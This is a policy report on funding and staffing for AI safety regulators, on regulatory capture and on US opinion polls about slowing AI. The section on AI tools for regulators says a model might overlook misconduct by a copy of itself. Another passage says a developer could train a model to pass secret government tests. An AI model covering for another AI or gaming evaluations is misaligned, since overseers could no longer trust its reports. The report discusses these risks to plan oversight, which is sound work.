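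Proposals for CAISI's budget vary by a factor of five. A House bill to establish CAISI in law would authorize $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allowed, Transformer reports. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. The Institute for Progress thinks a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million and a fully equipped one $84 million. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

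DSIT, the British department for science and technology, planned to cut the UK institute's annual budget from £66 million to £60 million in 2026 and hold it there until 2030. Then in October the government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over four years, that would raise the budget to £90 million a year. The institute's staff have tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's latest annual report.

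The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates frontier models. National regulators can't make up for the small safety staff, because only the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

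Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Office's compliance and safety units had a combined 71 people in August and expected about 40 more contract posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two units need at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts.

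The NSA has skilled hackers who already hold clearances and know how foreign governments attack networks, which is what the other three find hardest to get. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes how the president's June order gave tasks to the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency. That choice of agencies makes sense for tests of hacking, but much less for deciding whether a company has automated its own research, which calls for people who have trained large models.

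### Computers and model access

Testing on a small budget can make a model look safer than it is. In July, the UK institute warned that a model's apparent cyber risk depends on how much computing power testers use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The Institute for Progress's $84 million plan sets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million. Suppose one attempt at a difficult task costs $1,000 in computing and officials make 100 attempts in each risk area, enough to put an upper limit of about 3% on the model's success rate if it fails every time. Testing 24 releases in three risk areas would then cost $7.2 million. Adding monthly tests of internal models would raise the total to $21.6 million, more than the salaries and overheads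 of the 39 people running the tests. The $1,000 is a guess, and costs vary enormously with the task, but an agency could easily hire enough testers and still lack the money to run the tests.

Britain is better placed because its AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, in a program that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Its staff can use such machines to test open models, train their own tools and build simulated networks for a model to attack. These networks are cut off from the internet so that the attacks don't reach outside systems.

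A public supercomputer is less useful for testing a closed model. The developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers and lets testers query the model remotely, so the developer could in principle record a secret test and train its next model to pass it. To prevent that, officials need either a copy of the model on a secure government machine or firm rules about what the developer may log. The US Department of Energy already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which is one reason some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI into the department, according to Transformer.

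The Next Web reports that in the months before the EU's legal right of access took effect, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

### Competing with the companies for staff

The Institute for Progress bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025. The UK institute's advertised pay runs from £65,000 to £145,000. OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many research jobs in 2025 with salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares that could be worth more than the salary. Governments will not match that, but they can offer influence, early access to several companies' models and freedom from product deadlines, which is enough for some very good people. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, was CAISI's head of AI safety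 in July.

Britain uses a "technical allowance" to pay above civil service rates. At the top level, the UK institute pays a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, which nearly doubles the base. The employer's pension contribution of about 29% applies only to the base. In the United States, CAISI's parent agency can use special authorities to pay senior scientists above the usual cap, and the Institute for Progress thinks it will need to use them.

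Secondments bring in people whom an agency could not hire. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency, and either side can pay the salary. Researchers on loan from the developers would know the most about current training methods, but they would have a conflict of interest. The Institute for Progress considers secondments a stopgap that could not sustain even the minimal version of CAISI.

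Fellowships work in much the same way, except that someone else pays. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation to collect private money for programs at CAISI's parent agency, including fellowships. Contractors can build tests and supply rare skills, such as experience with dangerous pathogens, but they can't take responsibility for a halting order. The agency also still needs someone who can judge whether the contractors' tests are any good.

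Charging developers would raise far more money. Fees from banks fund federal bank examiners, and New York's new AI office will bill large developers for its costs. If six developers split the $84 million for a fully equipped CAISI equally, each would pay $14 million, or 0.14% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Congress would have to make the fee compulsory and let the agency spend it without a new vote every year. Otherwise the money would be subject to the same budget limits that held the House bill to $20 million.

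The regulator can also use AI for its own work, especially for reading. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions in July's break-in. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need about 35 eight-hour days. If an AI tool picked out the most suspicious 5%, the analyst could read those in under two days and spend a third day on a random sample of the rest to see what the tool had missed.

The best AI tools come from the companies under investigation. A model might overlook misconduct by a copy of itself, and confidential reports should not pass through a rival developer's servers. An agency could avoid both problems by running an open model on its own computers, though it would be somewhat weaker. Britain has accepted some dependence on developers. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury.

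### Whether expertise changes anything

Government testers have found flaws that developers then fixed. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

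More recent evidence favors the better-funded UK institute. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers choose which findings to publish, and CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities that neither it nor the developers wanted to make public.

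These successes made products safer without slowing any developer down. If anything, a developer that can fix a flaw in a day can launch sooner. To affect the pace of development, experts have to influence policymakers, and the two countries differ more in how much influence their experts have than in their budgets.

In June, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. CAISI's staff had the right skills, but no one was required to act on their findings. According to Transformer, the test results had little effect on the export control decision, which came out of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

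The UK institute has no legal powers either, but its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. On November 29 the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham called recursive self-improvement "a dangerous tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes the warning to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. Burnham also offered the institute's help to other countries, which will stretch its staff further.

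### Agency first or law first

Some people want to build up an agency's expertise before giving it rules to enforce. Officials who don't understand how developers train models will write rules that are easy to evade, and a regulator that loses its first big case may not get another chance. Weak enforcement is particularly bad for a coordinated slowdown, because a company that knows the inspectors are overstretched will expect its rivals to cheat, however large the fine. The EU is the usual cautionary example. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) summarizes reporting by The New York Times that shortages of staff and money are hampering enforcement there. An opinion article in European Business Review criticizes the EU for having a fifth of the capacity to oversee AI that one country has, even though that country has no law to implement.

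The opposite view is that legislatures rarely fund an office that has no legal duties. An agency with such duties can at least point to the work it is failing to do. In January, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026), but in November its regular funding was still $10 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing may happen until "some scary thing happens", after which politicians may suddenly want to strengthen CAISI.

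Legal duties also prompted the European office to act. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Britain shows that an agency can grow without legal duties if successive prime ministers want it to, though a future one could shrink it just as easily.

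The European timetable should worry supporters of the SAFE AI Act. The EU's law entered into force in August 2024, and the AI Office had two years to prepare before it could fine a model developer. After those two years, it had 71 people in the two units that matter most. SAFE would give CAISI 18 months, with a smaller starting staff and harder rules to write. Delaying hiring after the law passes would therefore be risky. Congress could release the hiring money and the special pay authority on the day the president signs, and begin with duties that need few people, such as a requirement to report planned training runs. CAISI could then learn how developers work while it recruits testers.

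## Keeping regulators independent of the companies

A regulator with plenty of staff and money can still end up serving the companies it oversees. That would undermine a coordinated slowdown, because a developer holds back only if it believes the regulator will catch and punish a rival that doesn't. If the rival has friends at the regulator, the developer has little reason to believe that will happen.

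### What counts as capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, treats regulation as something an industry buys. A government can keep out new competitors or hold prices up, and an industry can offer votes and money in return. Companies usually outbid the public because each company has far more at stake than each customer. If a rule costs 100 million customers $10 a year each and four companies share the proceeds equally, each company gains $250 million a year and will fight hard to keep the rule, while hardly any customer will write a letter to save $10.

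Stigler worried mainly about rules that keep competitors out. Later researchers added *corrosive capture*, in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. An AI company might gain from licensing rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet, or from a testing requirement that never stops a release.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a strict standard for claims of capture. The accuser must say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Critics often use a looser standard, alleging capture whenever a company gets something it wanted.

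Officials drafting President Trump's June order cut early government access from 90 days to 30, which benefited developers. To prove regulatory capture, a critic would also have to show that 90 days would have served the public better and that developers' lobbying, rather than the president's dislike of regulation, caused the change.

### How companies gain influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The team showed them a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

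Agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. By late 2025, Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new political groups, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic*.

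Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. One of them thought developers weren't seeking such rules because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026 (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The sample was small, and the interviews recorded what experts believed, which may differ from what companies achieved.

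*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, looked for signs of capture in news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News articles are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but much weaker evidence that they succeed.

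Of the routes to regulatory capture, control of information is probably the hardest to block. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts, many of whom have ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that one article on how to make AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies. Even an honest expert with such ties may study the risks that interest the companies.

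Officials may also go easy on a company that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later employed them. One of Wei's interviewees expected that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. Other interviewees did not think job changes were a major problem yet.

Officials with no legal right to inspect a model depend on the developer's goodwill. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models by agreement. A company they embarrass might give them its next model late or not at all, and testers can worry about this even if the company never threatens it.

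Some rules favor large firms even if nobody intends it. If a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. A large company can also benefit when a law adopts its existing practices, since its rivals have to pay to catch up. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing that builds on industry practice and brings in industry expertise "from the start", with the government keeping authority over the requirements. This is sensible advice for a government short of experts, but it would also give companies like Microsoft a say before anyone else.

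*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, could also try to steer a regulator. A profession that wanted to protect its jobs would have a strong motive to influence an agency that could slow AI down.

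### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new airliners are safe. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the unit that did this, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. Boeing paid the unit's employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

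By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. One new system, called MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. Boeing originally designed it for unusual high-speed maneuvers, but during development extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. MCAS still relied on a single sensor at a time. Key FAA officials didn't know about the stronger version, and the FAA agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual.

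In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for corrosive capture is fairly good. Nobody disputes that the public wanted safe planes. The FAA had been delegating more, and weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that manufacturers had sought, pushing the agency to delegate further. But Boeing also deceived the regulator. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them. Even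 an independent regulator can be fooled if it gets all its facts from the company.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf. Congress also barred the FAA from delegating the review of critical design features until it had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical systems, and a company that interferes with employees doing FAA work faces fines. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still couldn't do all the work itself.

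An AI regulator would face some of the same problems. It would have far fewer experts than the companies, and it would rely on tests run by the companies' own staff under commercial pressure, like the pressure on Boeing to match a new Airbus. A developer can also give a model better tools after officials have tested it, which closely parallels the late change to MCAS. A law could require a new review after any such change that makes the model much more capable.

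The comparison fails in other ways. The FAA could keep a plane on the ground and chose to share certification. No American agency has a comparable general power over AI models, so developers test themselves by default, and Congress would have to create the power before anyone could delegate it. The FAA also had detailed standards built on decades of accident investigations, whereas an AI examiner who disagreed with a developer would have much less to cite. Finally, other countries grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but foreign regulators would have no visible event to respond to if a company secretly automated its own research.

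Until 1996, the FAA was legally required to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation after critics complained that the two conflicted. CAISI's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests that it may face a similar conflict.

### The secret review framework

On August 4, 2026, the White House briefed selected companies on the review framework that the June order had called for. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Nolan wrote in Fortune that the framework covered closed models that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed a national security risk, but did not clearly define either condition.

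Open models appeared to be exempt from the framework, but smaller companies worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the exemption might not last. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. If officials extended the framework, these companies might have to follow rules that only their larger competitors had read.

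On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organizations asked the president to publish the framework. The groups ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Public Citizen. They warned in their letter that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", but accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security.

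The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued on September 1 to find out what the framework said, which companies were involved and what legal authority it rested on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Later that month the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government withheld all 30 of the remaining records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself.

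The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also said that 28 of the records identified the trusted partners cleared to receive a model early, and that these names came from companies' confidential customer lists. There is good reason to withhold the names, because a list of organizations holding an unreleased hacking model would show foreign spies where to look for it. The tests should stay secret too.

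The case for withholding the entire framework is much weaker. Officials could remove the technical thresholds and publish who makes each decision, how long it takes and how a developer can object. The government claimed it could not safely release any part of the document. It also relied on a legal protection for internal deliberations, which normally covers advice given before a decision rather than the rules an agency then follows. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told The Daily Signal that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by early November.

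Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether companies have captured the process, though it doesn't prove that they have. It also gives officials more room to favor some companies over others, and Protect Democracy accuses the administration of having pitted companies against one another before. Developers will work harder to please officials if they think approval depends on it.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

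David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture long before the company called for pacing. In October 2025 he said it was running a strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he called a proposed AI agency "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans wait in line for driving licenses. When Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in September, Sacks told the companies to stop asking for one "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin.

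In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar accusation from the other side of politics. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Rivals would have to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already used. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants the government to impose oversight and enforce it with severe penalties.

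Anthropic replies that its proposals protect small companies. In 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark argued for simple rules with thresholds that exempt start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*. Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, fits that description fairly well because its heaviest duties fall on large developers.

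These replies are stronger against the charge about start-ups than against the charge about Anthropic's closest rivals. Anthropic could reassure those rivals by supporting a shared ceiling on compute rather than a separate growth limit for each company, because a shared ceiling would let them catch up.

Kahn points out that food safety rules are easier for big restaurant chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing one would matter much more, and the comparison is too reassuring. But no limit on the pace of development has become law, so for now the charge of capture is a prediction. Wei and colleagues also warn that some companies make accusations of capture that serve their own interests. A company that opposes all regulation can use the accusation to discredit any rule its rivals support.

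### Safeguards

Publishing the criteria for decisions is the easiest protection. If two models get the same score and officials delay only one, anyone who knows the criteria can ask why. Officials can also disclose their meetings with companies. One of Wei's interviewees said that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings about AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023. Most of the interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough by itself, because people can see such an imbalance and still not act on it.

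A regulator funded by the companies it oversees is more independent when they can't withhold the money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it regulated, and banks could switch to a different regulator. Washington Mutual paid between 12% and 15% of the office's income. The office was slow to restrain the bank's risky lending, and the bank became the largest ever to fail in the United States. If six AI developers split a regulator's costs equally, each would pay about 17%, a larger share than Washington Mutual's, so the law should not let developers choose their regulator.

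Limits on job changes have a bigger drawback. A senior American bank examiner can't take a job at a bank they recently examined until a year after leaving the government. Congress could apply that rule to people who oversee AI developers, and extend it to outside evaluators. Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. But a long ban would put off many of the researchers governments most need, who would otherwise work at the companies. A sensible compromise might be to pay them during a one-year ban and bar them from any case involving a company whose shares they own.

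Having several evaluators helps only if the company doesn't choose among them, because it would tend to hire the most lenient. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Under the usual system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

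A regulator could apply the Gujarat approach to AI by assigning evaluators to developers and having a second team repeat some of the tests. The Gujarat researchers could recheck a chimney's emissions with a standard instrument, but no such instrument exists for the dangers of an AI model. Rechecks would therefore work best for facts such as how many chips a company used.

Courts can make an agency explain its decisions, and a judge can read secret records privately to decide whether the secrecy is justified. But lawsuits favor the companies, because a developer can nearly always challenge a limit it dislikes, while a member of the public who thinks the limit is too loose may struggle to show the personal injury that American courts require. Congress could narrow this gap by letting states sue when the agency fails to carry out a duty.

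Legislators can also read material withheld from the public, so Congress could require the administration to give its committees the full review framework, along with a list of every model that officials delayed and every exemption they granted. The committees would need their own publicly funded technical staff, because companies have sometimes funded such posts. Wei and colleagues also cite one count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. A private report to Congress would therefore work better alongside a public version that journalists and smaller developers could check.

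## What the public thinks about slowing AI

A legal limit on AI development will last only if enough voters would object to its repeal. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but they seem to care more about other issues. Pollsters have rarely asked whether people would still want a slowdown if they had to give something up for it.

### Support for slowing down

The most reliable poll since the September declarations comes from AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Between September 24 and 28, 2026, it interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error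 was 2.9 percentage points.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. On August 18, Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates how companies behave, asked 1,000 adults directly about pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 72% were in favor, half of them strongly. The sample was not random, though, and the question mentioned a benefit of slowing but no drawbacks.

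CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a position closer to Amodei's pacing than to Senator Sanders's ban. But a ban aimed only at future systems may be more popular. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

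Support for mandatory testing is at least as broad. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, in which 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13% opposed them. Asked to choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary review. President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary review eight days before the survey began. The institute, which favors stronger AI rules, designed the questions and recruited respondents through online panels that anyone can join.

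### Opinion since 2023

Support for slowing AI has changed little in three years. Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, lists a 2023 poll by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute and a 2026 poll by Ipsos. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) came between those polls, as did a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

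| Date | Proposal | In favor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Slow down AI development | 72% | YouGov, listed by Public Citizen |
| July–August 2025 | Temporarily pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% | Verasight |
| October 2025 | Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute |
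| March 2026 | AI development needs to slow down | 66% | Ipsos, listed by Public Citizen |
| August 2026 | Pause or slow AI so that each model can be evaluated more carefully | 72% | Just Capital |

The poll questions differ, so a gap of five or six points means little, but the polls would probably have shown a big change in opinion. Most Americans seem to have wanted a slowdown three years before Amodei did.

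The effect of the summer's events is hard to see in the polls. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of voters told Fox News in January that the use of AI was moving too quickly. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 71% of Americans told YouGov and The Economist in May that AI was evolving too quickly. In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, one poll found 50% and AP-NORC found 64%. The two September figures are 14 points apart, so differences between pollsters could easily hide any effect of the break-in. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question before and after.

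Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who had grown more skeptical of how businesses use AI and of what it will do to jobs. The overall decline probably began before the summer, because Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found in March that Americans were using AI more and liking it less.

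### How much people care

In May, nearly eight in ten registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In another poll in September, 1,502 registered voters were asked which of 13 issues they cared about, and AI came last (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

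These results are compatible, because people asked only about AI have no reason to call it unimportant, but ranking it against 12 other issues forces them to put something at the bottom. The ranking is the better guide to how people will vote. It is also more believable because an organization launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, paid for the poll, and Bores would presumably have preferred AI to rank higher.

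About 36% of people strongly favored a pause or slowdown in both Just Capital's survey and Verasight's. Strong support is a little more informative than total support, but people can easily tell a pollster that they feel strongly, and some of that 36% will still choose a candidate because of taxes or abortion.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its poll on the 2028 election "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". In the same series, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters already backed AI guardrails in the 2026 midterms. But voters may want a president to support a slowdown without choosing one for that reason. AI may become a higher priority for voters, since 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute in June that it would become a more important political issue. For now, a legislator can probably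 vote for a limit on AI development or ignore the idea without losing many voters.

### When the alternative changes

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative. The ban drew 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when it was mandatory safety standards. Support for a ban on local data centers, worded identically each time, also fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included AI safety rules.

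The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection. But it described the case for no regulation as holding users responsible for anything illegal they do with AI. Many opponents of regulation would have talked about China instead.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI that managed potential risks, and two in ten preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. This doesn't decisively answer the president's main argument against slowing, because the question didn't mention that the United States might lose its lead by being careful. Voters could choose caution and assume that America would stay ahead anyway. Pollsters could test this by asking whether developers should slow down even if Chinese companies then caught up.

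Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June and found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and slightly under half wanted the same for competing with China.

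Just Capital asked the same people about slowing AI and about the possible costs of doing so. It found that 72% supported pausing or slowing, while 40% said it would be a major problem if the United States lost its technological or military dominance as a result. Those figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of Americans must support a pause or slowdown even though they would see that loss as a major problem. The true overlap is probably larger. Just Capital didn't ask how many supporters would change their minds if the loss became likely.

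Wording affects how people answer questions about a pause even when the questions don't mention China. Verasight's question began by telling people that some experts had proposed a pause, but not that other experts opposed it. In the spring of 2023, YouGov tried several ways of asking about a six-month pause and found support of 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities, a research group, then used more neutral wording and estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one, but a politician who expected 70% support might find less once opponents had advertised against a pause.

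Losing medical benefits may be a stronger argument against slowing AI than competition with China, because people can imagine needing a cure. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. At least 22% must therefore hold both views, but they may not expect regulation to affect medicine. A survey experiment could test the argument by randomly dividing people into two groups, telling one that a slowdown might delay treatments by a year, and asking both the same question about slowing down. A third group could read about the Hugging Face break-in instead.

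Hardly any of these questions describe a coordinated slowdown. That might be more popular than slowing alone, since it addresses the worry about losing the lead. But 35% of Just Capital's respondents thought getting international companies to cooperate would be a major problem, so some people might dismiss the idea as unrealistic.

### Who should be in charge

Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but don't expect it to do so well. In October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarized a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. Most also wanted the government to write new regulations. Confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly was 39% in 2023 and 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling.

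Polls on who should oversee AI seem to disagree because they offer different choices. In the December Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, so 61% chose some part of government. The AI Policy Institute offered only two choices and found a similar split, with 62% preferring government-led safety standards and 24% preferring company-led ones. In Just Capital's poll, the most popular option was a federal agency like the one that approves drugs, at 23%, but three kinds of body made up of industry leaders or experts drew a combined 42%.

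The answer choices matter just as much when pollsters ask about the political parties. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better, while 46% chose the Republicans. In September, AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party to handle it well, and 39% did. Only 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same month, found a significant advantage for the Democrats. A party that promised a slowdown would have to persuade many people who trust neither party that it would carry it out.

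### Party, age and experience

The two parties look far apart in some polls and almost identical in others.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% |
| Very important for the US to lead in AI (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% |

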